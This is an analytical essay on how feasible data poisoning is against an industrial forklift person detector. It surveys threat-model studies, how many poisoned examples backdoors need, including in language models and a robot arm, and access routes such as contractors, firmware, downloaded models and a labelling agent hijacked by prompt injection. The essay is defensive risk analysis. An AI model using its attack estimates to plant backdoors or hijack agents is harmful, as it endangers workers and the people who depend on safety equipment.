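A more basic objection is that researchers rarely explain how the attacker gets access to the data. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection about research on large language models. It tabulates the threat models in earlier work, all of which give the attacker partial or full access to some of the data. Yet developers usually keep their data private, filter it and supervise its annotators. The paper concludes that the assumption of access is "not properly and sufficiently justified".

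He and colleagues also argue that language models go through several stages of training, and later stages can dilute poison from earlier ones. They say that traditional models, with a single round of training and testing, preserve poison better, so the argument applies less well to a person detector. The forklift detector is trained in only two stages. The second might dilute poison in the downloaded network, but no later stage would dilute poison in the supplier's own labels.

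He and colleagues accept that some routes for poisoning a dataset might work, such as editing Wikipedia shortly before someone copies it or joining the annotation workforce. They want researchers to demonstrate that poison can get into a dataset before studying what it does there. That seems fair, because a result about how poisoned data affects a model doesn't show how likely the data is to be poisoned.

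### What 271 practitioners reported about access

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI to measure how common the necessary access is. The survey ran from April to July 2023, and its participants were a separate group from the 139 in their earlier survey. About half had models in production. Healthcare accounted for 15.5% of the participants' companies, cybersecurity for 13.7%, and carmakers and their suppliers for 9.2%.

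About 25 of the respondents work in the automotive industry, so this survey comes closer to the makers of safety components than the other surveys do. But Grosse and colleagues do not report the answers by industry, so readers cannot tell whether those 25 answered differently from the rest.

When asked about third-party access, 71.6% of participants said their training data was not accessible, and 6.6% said it was public. Most of the others presumably skipped the question, since 70 people submitted incomplete questionnaires. Among those who answered, about 92% had closed data. Only 4.7% of participants gave third parties access to both the training data and the model's inputs, which Grosse and colleagues consider necessary for a backdoor.

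The second requirement does not suit machinery well, because anyone who walks in front of a forklift supplies an input to its detector, even if the business stops strangers from sending queries to the model.

Grosse and colleagues then compared how much data researchers alter with how much outsiders might be able to alter. They took the research figures from the survey by Cinà and colleagues. Of 16 papers on indiscriminate poisoning, 13 described attacks that altered 10–30% of the training data, and the other three described attacks that altered more. Of 32 papers on backdoors or targeted poisoning (ten were on targeted poisoning), 20 described attacks that altered 10–30%, and the other 12 described attacks that altered less.

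To represent practice, Grosse and colleagues used the share of training data that came from public sources. About 30% of participants used no public data, and about 20% used some, but for less than 10% of their training data. At most 30% drew more than 30% of their data from public sources. The range that researchers study most, 10–30%, was the least common, with at most 10.7% of participants. They conclude that many poisoning papers study situations that seldom occur.

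The rarity of the middle range is weak evidence for the conclusion, though the conclusion may well be right. An attack that needs 20% of the data would also work on a company that takes 60% of its data from public sources, if the attacker controls a third of that public data. The relevant group is therefore everyone above the threshold, and up to 41% of participants took more than 10% of their data from public sources.

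A better reason to doubt the papers is that no single attacker controls all the public data a company uses. If a dataset is 60% public and an attacker controls 1% of the public images, the attacker can poison 0.6% of the dataset. On that reasoning, even the companies that rely most on public data are safe from an attack that needs to poison 10%. They are still vulnerable to attacks that need very little poisoned data, and a published attack may need much less than the researcher chose to use.

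### What "not accessible" leaves out

The survey doesn't show that 71.6% of companies are safe from data poisoning.

Grosse and colleagues count employees and clients as part of the company's circle, not as third parties. A company whose own staff could alter every label would therefore still be in the 71.6%. Labelling contractors are a borderline case, and some participants may have counted them as third parties while others did not.

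Training data that third parties cannot access now may also have come from public sources. Among participants with inaccessible training data, 47.1% used nothing from public sources, but about 42% used at least some, and 17% got more than half of their data that way. An attacker could have altered the public data before the company downloaded it. Only about a third of the whole sample had training data that was closed to third parties and included nothing from public sources.

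Companies also download models, and an attacker who plants a backdoor in one doesn't need access to the company's own data. Almost half of the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned third-party models, and only 24.3% said they used none. The forklift supplier is among the more careful companies on data because it films its own images, but it also fine-tunes a third-party model.

Finally, participants could report only the access they knew about, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the real threat may therefore be higher. They also found that every threat model they examined applied to at least some of the companies, so they question how often researchers' assumptions hold without dismissing the attacks.

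However, companies with more AI experience tended to take less of their data from public sources. The correlation was weak (−0.24), but if it extends to suppliers of safety components, those suppliers may be less exposed than the average participant.

### When a generous assumption is the right one

Whether a study should assume a strong attacker depends on its purpose. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, a 2026 paper on proving how much poisoning a model can withstand, assumes that the attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the parameter values at every step of training, and can replace a set number of examples with anything. This is unrealistic as a description of a saboteur but sensible for a guarantee, because a model that withstands this attacker also withstands one who knows less. In a paper that demonstrates an attack, the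 same assumptions make the attack look easier than it is.

Researchers can also make assumptions that favour the defender. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, criticise earlier work for testing defences against one backdoor at a time, although several people could poison the same public dataset. They put six different backdoors into a set of traffic-sign images, poisoning about 10% of it. A model trained on the images learned all six backdoors and stayed accurate on clean images. With existing defences in place, the triggers still worked 84% of the time on average.

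Alex and colleagues cut this to about 10% with their own defence, which discards 40% of the training data and needs 250 examples that the developer knows to be clean. They consider a large external dataset that nobody can check by hand. The general photographs used to train the forklift supplier's downloaded network fit that description much better than the supplier's own images do.

Newer work states the assumptions about access more explicitly but doesn't establish how often they hold in practice. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing the risk of attacks on machine learning, divides poisoning into variants according to whether the attacker knows the model, has the real training data or only a substitute, and gets feedback during training or afterwards. A company could use this list to rule out variants that don't fit its circumstances. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks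 in Supervised Learning* (2026) still lists attackers with partial knowledge, or with control of only a small part of the pipeline, as future work. The survey by Grosse and colleagues still appears to be the only attempt to count how many companies give attackers the access that the research assumes.

Some attackers need none of the disputed powers. The dishonest contractor in the forklift example could mark images of kneeling workers as empty without knowing the network, predicting any exact image or breaking into a database. Cinà and colleagues describe subpopulation attacks that work by changing labels alone. The four objections don't rule out the contractor, so the threat depends on whether the contractor's 2.5% of the labels, or far fewer, would be enough for the attack to work.

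## How much of the training data must an attacker alter?

Many published attacks alter 10–30% of the training data. To do that to the forklift supplier, an attacker would have to falsify everything that 4 to 12 of its 40 contractors produce. A single dishonest contractor handles 5,000 images (2.5%) and would presumably want to falsify far fewer to avoid attention.

How much of the training data an attacker must alter depends largely on the attacker's goal. Ruining a model's accuracy requires altering a large share of the data, while some backdoors need only a few hundred poisoned examples, regardless of how much clean data there is. The best evidence that so few examples can be enough comes from language models, and the results for images are more mixed.

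### Why general damage takes so much data

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to outweigh the clean examples, which keep teaching it the right answers. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out what this requires. Each example pulls the parameters in some direction, and training can settle at parameters $w$ only if the pulls cancel out. Write $g_c$ for the average pull of the clean examples at $w$, $g_p$ for the average pull of the poisoned ones, and $\lambda$ for the poison fraction. Then

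$$(1-\lambda)\,g_c + \lambda\,g_p = 0.$$

For training to settle on a bad model $w$, the average loss gradient of the poisoned examples at $w$ must be $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$ times as large as that of the clean examples and point in the opposite direction, where $\lambda$ is the poisoned fraction of the training data. For the contractor's 2.5%, this factor is 39.

Some models allow this. In least-squares regression, which fits a line to numbers, one absurd value can pull as hard as the attacker likes, so any poison fraction will do. Logistic regression, a basic classifier, limits how hard an example can pull against the clean data. Lu and colleagues derive a threshold from that limit:

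$$\frac{\text{poisoned examples}}{\text{clean examples}} \geq \frac{\langle w, g_c \rangle}{0.28},$$

where $\langle w, g_c \rangle$ measures how strongly the clean data pull along the direction of $w$. Below the threshold, no set of poisoned examples can produce $w$, however cleverly someone designs them. The threshold belongs to one particular bad model, and another bad model may be easier to reach. Still, they found the same kind of threshold in most of the classifiers they examined, including neural networks.

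The damage in practice is correspondingly small. An earlier attack by the same researchers added about 1,500 poisoned images to CIFAR-10, or 3%, and lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a widely used image network, by 5.54 percentage points. The same fraction of poisoned data lowered a logistic classifier's accuracy on handwritten digits by 2.79 points. Editing that classifier's parameters directly would lower its accuracy by 22.55 points while changing the parameters less than the poisoning did. Much worse models therefore exist close to the original classifier, but 3% of poisoned data did not produce one.

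### Why a backdoor can take so little

A trigger that never appears in the clean data has nothing to compete with. Suppose a simple classifier has an input $t$ that equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent, and that this input has its own weight $v$. Each training example changes the weight by

$$\Delta v = \eta\,(y - p)\,t,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $y$ is the label (1 or 0) and $p$ is the probability that the model currently gives to label 1. For every clean example $t$ is 0, so $v$ stays where it is. The total push on $v$ in one pass through the data comes from the poisoned examples alone, and a million extra clean images would not reduce it. (Real networks are messier, because the same parameters serve many purposes at once.)

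The formula also explains one way backdoors fail. If the model can already classify a poisoned image correctly, $p$ is close to $y$ and the weight hardly changes. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that a standard trigger on correctly labelled images has little effect, because the model can classify them without it. The attacker must also change the label or make the image hard to recognise without the trigger.

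*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* compares the two kinds of attack using 8,000 small images of digits or clothing and three simple classifiers. Giving 400 images (5%) random wrong labels lowered accuracy by between 0.55 and 5.15 percentage points. Putting a white square on 400 images and changing their labels to one chosen class created a backdoor that worked at least 96.7% of the time and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 0.7 points. The experiment did not include neural networks or any poison fraction below 5%, so it doesn't show how few images would have been enough.

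### Attacks that depend on the laboratory setup

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) repeated four well-known attacks on image classifiers, two targeted (including feature collision) and two backdoor, and then changed one condition at a time. Under conditions close to those of the original papers, the attacks succeeded between 69% and 92% of the time, using 5 to 800 poisoned images.

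Ordinary changes to the training made the attacks much weaker. Developers routinely flip and crop training images at random to add variety. When Schwarzschild and colleagues did this and used a more common training algorithm, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51%, and that of the other targeted attack fell from 88% to 19%. One of the backdoors dropped from 69% to 18% when the victim used ResNet-18. Flipping the target photograph left to right, which hardly changes it for a human viewer, cut feature collision's success rate to 7%.

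They then built a benchmark with stricter rules. The attacker could change 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, but only slightly, and the victim trained a network from scratch. Five of the six attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time, and the sixth succeeded 26% of the time. In a second test, the victim fine-tuned only the last layer of an existing network on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. The best attack succeeded 85% of the time if the attacker knew the network and 8.5% if the attacker didn't.

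That 85% is worrying for a supplier that starts from a publicly downloadable network, because 25 images is very few. The other results are good news for defenders, but they cover only attacks that keep the labels correct and change the images slightly. Those limits suit an outsider whose images go to honest labellers. They leave a large gap by excluding the cruder method of adding a visible trigger and changing the label, which is easier for anyone who controls both the images and the labels.

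#### The same attack, at 26% and at 79%

Gradient matching, the best attack in the from-scratch test, is also the one that Xu and colleagues used on photographs of planes. They too altered 1% of CIFAR-10, yet their average success rate was 79%. Their attacker knew the victim's architecture, whereas in the test by Schwarzschild and colleagues the attacker prepared the images on one architecture and the score was an average over three. The training procedures and the choice of targets also differed, so knowledge of the architecture probably explains some, but not necessarily all, of the gap.

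Xu and colleagues also varied the amount of poison, using less on the ten photographs that unpoisoned models recognised least reliably and more on the ten they recognised most reliably.

| Poisoned images, out of 50,000 | Success on the least reliably recognised | Success on the most reliably recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.1%) | 70% | not tested |
| 125 (0.25%) | 97.5% | not tested |
| 500 (1%) | 100% | 63.8% |
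| 1,000 (2%) | not tested | 77.5% |
| 2,500 (5%) | not tested | 72.5% |

Fifty poisoned images worked about as well on the first group of photographs as 2,500 did on the second. For the second group, raising the poisoned share from 1% to 5% barely helped, so no realistic amount of poison may make such an attack dependable. These percentages are rough because each group had only ten photographs. Some of the easy successes may also have had little to do with the poison, since unpoisoned models in the larger experiment already gave the attacker's chosen answer for 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of photograph and class.

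Asking how many images an attacker needs for targeted poisoning therefore makes sense only if the target is described.

### How many participants an attacker could control

In federated learning, phones or organisations each train on their own data and send the resulting changes to a central server, which averages them. An attacker who controls some of the participants can poison the shared model. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) examines how many participants an attacker could realistically control.

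Earlier papers on attacks meant to cause general damage assumed that the attacker controls 20–50% of participants. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an attacker who only tampers with data could reach at most about 0.1% of participants, and that one who breaks into devices and edits their updates could reach at most about 0.01%. They simulated both kinds of attack using images of handwritten characters, CIFAR-10 and shopping records, spread over 1,000 to 34,000 participants.

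At 0.1%, wrong labels lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 85.1%, even though the server had no defence and each attacker submitted far more data than an honest participant. (For the handwritten characters, the paper reports a loss of 2 points in one place and about 5 in another.) A simple limit on the size of each update kept the loss to at most 1 point. The attack's effect is limited partly because the server asks only a few participants for updates in each round, so many rounds include no attacker.

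Shejwalkar and colleagues based their judgement of realistic compromise rates on phones, and the rates do not transfer to a small supply chain. One of the forklift supplier's 40 contractors is already 2.5% of the workforce, 25 times the 0.1% they consider realistic for data poisoning. Their simulations of companies training a model together are closer to industry. Data poisoning had no effect in those simulations, but the attackers were a small fraction of the companies' users. The researchers dismissed a compromised company as unlikely because contracts bind the companies and professionals maintain their systems.

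The study also covers only attacks on overall accuracy. According to its appendix, simple label changes can insert a backdoor into federated learning even when the server uses advanced defences, though the same changes leave overall accuracy unchanged. The low losses are therefore what we would expect when altered examples compete with clean ones, and they provide little evidence about backdoors.

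### 250 documents in a very large training set

The strongest evidence that a small number of poisoned documents can be enough comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

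The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, causing about four times the disruption that Souly and colleagues count as a success. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no visible difference. The 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate. In another experiment, packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made each of them less effective. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data to learn the trigger, which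 would fit the simple formula for the trigger's weight.

The experiments did not test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors. The experiments also did not establish whether an attacker needs more poisoned data to implant more complicated behaviour.

*SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, each meant to install a backdoor that makes an AI agent call a software tool without the user noticing. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the earlier figure of 250 did not hold in this setting. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

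Images follow the rule less closely. If only the count mattered, enlarging the dataset while keeping 1% of it poisoned should make attacks steadily stronger, because it adds poisoned images. Schwarzschild and colleagues tried this with their four attacks and saw no consistent trend. Results are also mixed for models that take both images and text. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), a backdoor with a visible patch worked 98.8% of the time when 10% of the examples were poisoned and never when 0.1% were. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), image triggers that performed poorly at 1% all worked well at about 5%.

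### One to three demonstrations for a robot arm

The experiment in *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, July 2026) used the fewest poisoned examples of any described here, and it was run on a physical robot arm. The model, smolVLA, is openly available and turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Bühler and Schutera fine-tuned it on 320 recorded demonstrations of the arm picking up a Lego brick and placing it on a black square. They added zero, one or three poisoned demonstrations, in which the instruction contained an invented command word and the arm went to one fixed position instead of doing the task.

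| Poisoned demonstrations | Success without the command word | Success with the command word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

Three poisoned demonstrations gave the robot arm a clear backdoor. It did the task as well as before until somebody used the trigger word, and then it locked into a fixed position.

The result for one demonstration is weaker than it looks. An unfamiliar word in the instruction already disrupts the unpoisoned model, so the fair comparison is 25 successes in 90 attempts (27.8%) against 6 (6.7%). The arm also moved more or less as usual and failed to finish, rather than going to the fixed position. Each row of the table comes from a single trained model, and fine-tuning the same model twice can give different results.

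A demonstration is also a much larger unit than an image. It lasts 15 seconds, and the model can learn from every moment of it. Bühler and Schutera mention a community collection of 22,900 demonstrations with 10.6 million frames, or about 460 frames each. If their own demonstrations are of similar length, three poisoned ones contain well over a thousand frames, which no longer seems so different from the counts for language models. Three is still about 1% of their demonstrations.

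They estimate that poisoning the whole community collection would take about 230 demonstrations, or the same 1% of the total. If the number of poisoned demonstrations matters rather than their share, three might be enough. They acknowledge that nobody has tested the attack at that scale, or with other robots, tasks and command words. The attack only stopped the arm from working. They leave it to future work to test whether a trigger could make a robot do something else.

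### What carries over to a person detector

The most relevant experiments are on networks that locate objects in images, because the forklift detector has no written instructions in which an attacker could hide a trigger phrase. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) gives success rates for a trigger pattern that someone could print on clothing. The last column shows how many of the forklift supplier's 200,000 images each poison fraction represents.

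| Poison fraction | Attack success | Equivalent for the forklift detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.5% | 2,000 images |
| 2% | 78.3% | 4,000 images |
| 5% | 85.0% | 10,000 images |
| 10% | 85.9% | 20,000 images |
| 50% | 90.0% | 100,000 images |

An attacker gets most of the benefit from poisoning the first few per cent of the training data, so a backdoor in a detector needs less than the 10–30% used in many papers. *CIS-BA* (2025), where the trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead, found that the attack's success levelled off once the poisoned share passed 0.9%, which would be 1,800 forklift images. If the number of poisoned images matters more than their share for detectors as well, the attacker could need fewer than 1,800, because the supplier's extra clean images would not protect the detector. The detector's design also matters. In *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022)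 could not put a backdoor that hides people into one common type of detector by poisoning data alone, although this worked on several other types.

By these figures, an attacker would need to alter 2,000 to 4,000 images, which is within one contractor's 5,000. But the contractor can change only the labels, so the number needed would be different.

#### Why the contractor's position is weaker than it looks

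A contractor who cannot add a trigger to the images has to use something that is already in them. Suppose 4,000 of the 200,000 images show somebody in an orange cap, and the labelling platform distributes images at random. The dishonest contractor receives about 100 of these and leaves the person unmarked. The other 39 contractors receive about 3,900 and mark the person correctly. The orange cap now has plenty of competition, and in terms of the formula, the clean examples have $t = 1$ and push the weight back. (The numbers are invented.)

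The same problem affects a contractor who marks kneeling workers as absent, because honest colleagues label about 97.5% of the kneeling workers. No experiment described here measured this case, but it resembles general damage much more than a backdoor with an unfamiliar trigger. The contractor's best chance would be to use a feature that occurs almost only in their batch. If the platform sent all the images from one warehouse to the contractor, that warehouse's uniform would be such a feature.

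In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) planted a backdoor by changing only labels, so the trigger never appeared in a training image. They calculated how a model with an ordinary backdoor would develop during training, then chose wrong labels for clean images that would make a new model develop in the same way. Changing 2% of CIFAR-10's labels, about 1,000, produced a backdoor that worked 99.4% of the time and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.8 points.

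The method chooses the thousand labels to change from the whole training set, not from one contractor's share. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), a study of how to detect such attacks, found that in an attack meant to get trucks classified as deer, 1,297 of the 1,500 changed labels belonged to images of trucks. If 40 contractors divided CIFAR-10 evenly, each would see about 125 trucks. One contractor therefore could not carry out that attack, but somebody with access to the supplier's complete label file could.

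#### Small datasets, rare classes and sensors

Many industrial datasets are smaller than the forklift supplier's, so a fixed number of poisoned images makes up a larger share of them. For example, 250 images are 0.125% of 200,000 but 5% of 5,000. A larger share makes the poisoned images easier to spot, particularly where engineers can look at every image, but it does not necessarily make the attack harder to carry out.

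Unbalanced data may help the attacker. Industrial data often contain thousands of ordinary scenes for every dangerous one, and *RPP* (2026) reports that in extremely unbalanced datasets, poisoning 0.3% of the data can produce a backdoor that works more than 95% of the time. For the forklift supplier, that would be 600 images. The same study found that attacks were less effective when they used both little poison and a small trigger.

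For sensor data such as vibration or motion readings, there is almost no evidence on how much an attacker must alter. *CLIP-guided Diffusion Model for Backdoor Generation in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) backdoors models that recognise people's activities from sensors, but it poisons 10% of the data throughout, so it does not show whether less would work. Bühler and Schutera's robot arm experiment comes closest to testing a small number of poisoned examples on a moving machine, but its trigger was a word, not a sensor reading.

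There also appears to be no published experiment that adds poisoned images to a curated set of industrial camera footage, starting with a few dozen, until a person detector fails. Based on object detectors in other settings and on language models, a reasonable estimate for the forklift detector is a few hundred to a few thousand poisoned images if the attacker can supply both images and labels. If the attacker is a single contractor who is assigned images at random, 5,000 labels may well not be enough.

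## How could someone reach the training data of an industrial safety component?

To plant a backdoor in the forklift detector, an attacker would probably have to supply a few hundred to a few thousand images and their labels. Whether anyone could do that depends on where the supplier gets its data. Each access path can be judged by who has access, how many examples one person handles, whether changes are recorded, and whether anyone has actually used the path.

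Much of the evidence on actual use consists of researchers' demonstrations that an attack is possible. Most of the real incidents are thefts, which involve copying data rather than altering it.

### Cameras and field recordings

The forklift data comes from customers' warehouses. Anyone who works there can walk in front of a truck's camera, and the technicians who maintain the trucks can handle the video before it reaches the supplier.

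Suppose the supplier takes about 25,000 training images from each of eight warehouses. A worker who appears in 2% of one warehouse's images could put an odd armband in 500 of them by wearing it every day. That might be enough images for a backdoor, but the worker doesn't control the labels. An honest contractor will still draw a box around the worker, and the detector will learn to detect people who wear the armband.

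Staging scenes is also laborious. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) judged from their work with deployed vision systems that fooling a camera with projections or printed patterns takes an attacker much more effort than replacing the image file. They were writing about models already in service, but the comparison should hold for training images too. A technician who copies video off the trucks could replace whole files, and if nobody kept the originals, nobody could check the replacements against them.

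There seems to be no published case of anyone poisoning an industrial model this way. CISA and its partner agencies still advise plant operators to find out who can view or modify the training data their equipment produces, especially if an AI vendor has remote, cloud or offshore access to it.

### Labelling contractors

Companies outsource labelling for safety-critical vision systems. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinationals, cites a 2025 investigation into workers in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving car division. They worked for the labelling company Scale AI and reported earning less than the legal minimum wage.

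According to internal documents obtained by Inc. magazine and described in Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contractors flooded a Scale AI project for Google with gibberish, wrong information and AI-generated text between March 2023 and April 2024. A former manager said there were no background checks, and some contractors the company had caught returned by disguising their location. Scale AI disputes the story and says it removed spam before customers received anything.

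This real incident suggests that strangers can get a lot of bad work into a large project. However, the spammers wanted to be paid without doing the work, whereas a saboteur would have to produce labels that look like honest work. The spammers' task was also different, since they were asked to write text rather than draw boxes around pedestrians.

Labelling platforms can keep detailed records. Workers told Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, that the tools could track their activity and capture screenshots, and a source told the paper that the purpose was accurate payment. Scale AI evidently used some records of this kind, since TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes spreadsheets that marked some contractors as "cheating". (The spreadsheets were in public Google Docs, which is less reassuring.)

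The automotive industry's records may be worse. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes about labelling for automated driving. They identified 18 recurring problems, including limited review and poor logging. One expert said that reviewing so much data by hand was not economically viable, and another described labelling companies that aimed for 95% accuracy. If that meant 95% of images, the forklift supplier would accept 10,000 wrong labels with the same target, twice as many as one contractor handles in total.

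Requirements pass through several companies before they reach the labellers, who often don't know what the data is for. This makes it harder for a saboteur to target a particular product. A contractor who draws boxes around people in warehouse images can guess that the data is for a truck, but may not know whose truck it is.

Someone further up the chain can change far more labels. A reviewer who checks the work of ten contractors can change 50,000, and the engineer whose script joins the boxes to the images can change all 200,000.

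### Shared, purchased and simulated data

The forklift supplier films its own images, but some projects get most or all of theirs from shared datasets. *Learning-Based Vision Systems for Semi-Autonomous Forklift Operation in Industrial Warehouse Environments* (2025) describes a pallet detector built on 1,694 images. 1,523 came from Roboflow, a platform where users share datasets, and the researchers took only 171 themselves, in a warehouse. *Integration of Object Detection and Small VLMs for Construction Safety Hazard Identification* (2026) used only public datasets for its detector of workers and heavy machinery, 10,568 images in all. Both are research projects, and a supplier preparing for certification would have more reason to be selective about its data.

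Many strangers can contribute to community datasets. The robotics collection that Bühler and Schutera discuss combined 481 datasets, with an average of about 48 demonstrations each. They think an attacker might need 230 poisoned demonstrations, which is about as many as five average datasets contain. An attacker can make these without a robot by reusing existing recordings. However, Bühler and Schutera poisoned their own data and did not test whether the platform would have accepted or detected a poisoned upload.

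Someone who buys a dataset usually learns little about the files' history, and whoever compiled it could have altered any of them. Data scraped from the web has the same weakness, and many more strangers could have altered it, but it is a poor substitute for footage from real warehouses.

Suppliers can also generate images with a simulator, which labels each image automatically. An engineer who alters the digital model of a worker, or the rule that writes the labels, changes every image that depends on it, which could be tens of thousands. Programmers normally keep a history of such edits, so this method is more likely than most to leave a record. There appear to be no known cases of it.

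### Storage and training servers

Anyone who can write to the supplier's storage can alter every image and label. That includes engineers, system administrators, perhaps some of the cloud provider's staff, and intruders who have stolen a login. Storage systems can log changes, but an administrator may be able to edit the log.

*AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported breaches at three technology companies and described hackers harvesting access tokens, the digital keys that let a program use an AI service. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) covered the theft of customers' prompts from three AI hosting firms. These were real incidents, but the reported harm was theft rather than altered training data.

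A stolen key may let its holder change data as well as read it. Between July and November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing traceable links and credentials. BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* that third parties then used the planted credentials for Amazon's cloud. If a supplier had pasted a real key with permission to change its training images into a prompt, the same people could have changed those images.

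Break-ins may also be getting easier. Arghire describes hackers using AI-assisted tools to speed up their attacks. BagheeraAltered relays Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's warning about essential infrastructure, where many connected systems run on equipment that cannot receive conventional security updates. An intruder at the forklift supplier might still have no interest in warehouse photographs.

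### Hardware, firmware and downloaded models

Several recent demonstrations target the systems that software runs on. In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium showed that an attacker who controlled a computer's low-level software could change a model's parameters while it was running. According to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), the chip maker NVIDIA took part in the work. A Taiwanese news report, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), adds that such an attack can take less than a minute, and that one altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory protection blocks them.

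Checking the model file beforehand does not prevent tampering, because a component with enough privileges can alter the model after "the normal verification steps have completed", according to the Eclypsium report quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) identifies the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target.

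Other researchers have demonstrated different routes:

- *GPUHammer* (2025) flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA graphics processor by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory. Osborne (2026), in *AI’s hidden attack surface*, reports that a single flipped bit could reduce a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.
- *HAMLOCK* (2025) divided a backdoor between a model and a chip, on the assumption that an outside manufacturer had tampered with the chip. The model looks clean when examined alone.
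- *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes how a compromised compiler or converter can add malicious logic after training. The forklift supplier would run into this if it had to convert its network for the truck's onboard chip.

These attacks are not data poisoning, but they are relevant because an attacker with this much access could alter either the data or the model. Eclypsium, which sells protection against such attacks, has also warned that flaws in the management firmware of NVIDIA's DGX servers could let a remote attacker control everything on the server, including training datasets. The warning describes a possible attack, not an actual incident. The October demonstration involved chatbots, so it doesn't show how easily someone could do the same to a computer inside a forklift.

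A downloaded model can arrive with a backdoor already in it. In a demonstration by the security firm CertiK, tiny differences in how processors do arithmetic triggered such a backdoor (The Hacker News, *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware*, 2026).

### Retraining from customers' data

Suppose the forklift supplier has trucks in 60 warehouses two years after release. Each truck saves an image when it stops for a person. A warehouse worker clears the stop by choosing "person" or "nothing there" on a screen, and the supplier uses that answer as a label to train the next version. Someone who gives five false answers a shift contributes 1,100 wrong labels over 220 shifts.

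The worker handles fewer labels than a contractor but can also influence what the camera sees, so this arrangement gives an employee of the customer control of both the image and the label. If the supplier sent the images to its usual labellers instead, the worker would again control only the image.

This path has the clearest record of real poisoning, including the attacks on Gmail's spam filter, VirusTotal and Tay, but none of these were in industry. The forklift supplier would at least know which site each image came from, and probably which login was used to clear the stop.

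Some customers may close this path by refusing to let vendors train on their operating data. CISA and its partners note that operators may not want such training because the data can contain trade secrets or other sensitive information, and recommend a written policy on how vendors may use it.

### AI agents that label data and write code

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A supplier could have one agent label all 200,000 images and another write the script that joins the labels to the images. Using a single labelling agent would remove the 2.5% cap on what one contractor can falsify, because whoever controls that agent can affect every label.

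An attacker could use prompt injection to control an AI agent that has access to the training data, without needing a login. For instance, the attacker could hide instructions in the description of a downloaded dataset. If the agent works under an engineer's account, the log may attribute its changes to the engineer.

eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (August 2026) reported a demonstration that comes close to this scenario. Researchers exploited a flaw in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for AI agents, to reach Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, and persistently changed a model's behaviour. NVIDIA has patched the flaw. If a supplier had been using such a model to label images, every label it produced after the attack would have been suspect.

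Human checks may not catch this. One of the experts interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues said that annotators trusted automatic labels too much and effectively approved them without checking. Outside AI services also give another party access to the data, and a hosting firm that can read a customer's images could presumably return false labels too. No published incident appears to involve an attacker poisoning industrial training data through an agent, but companies have only recently started using agents this way.

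### The access paths compared

The quantities in this table come from the invented forklift example.

| Access path | Who has access | What one person can alter | Record of changes | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
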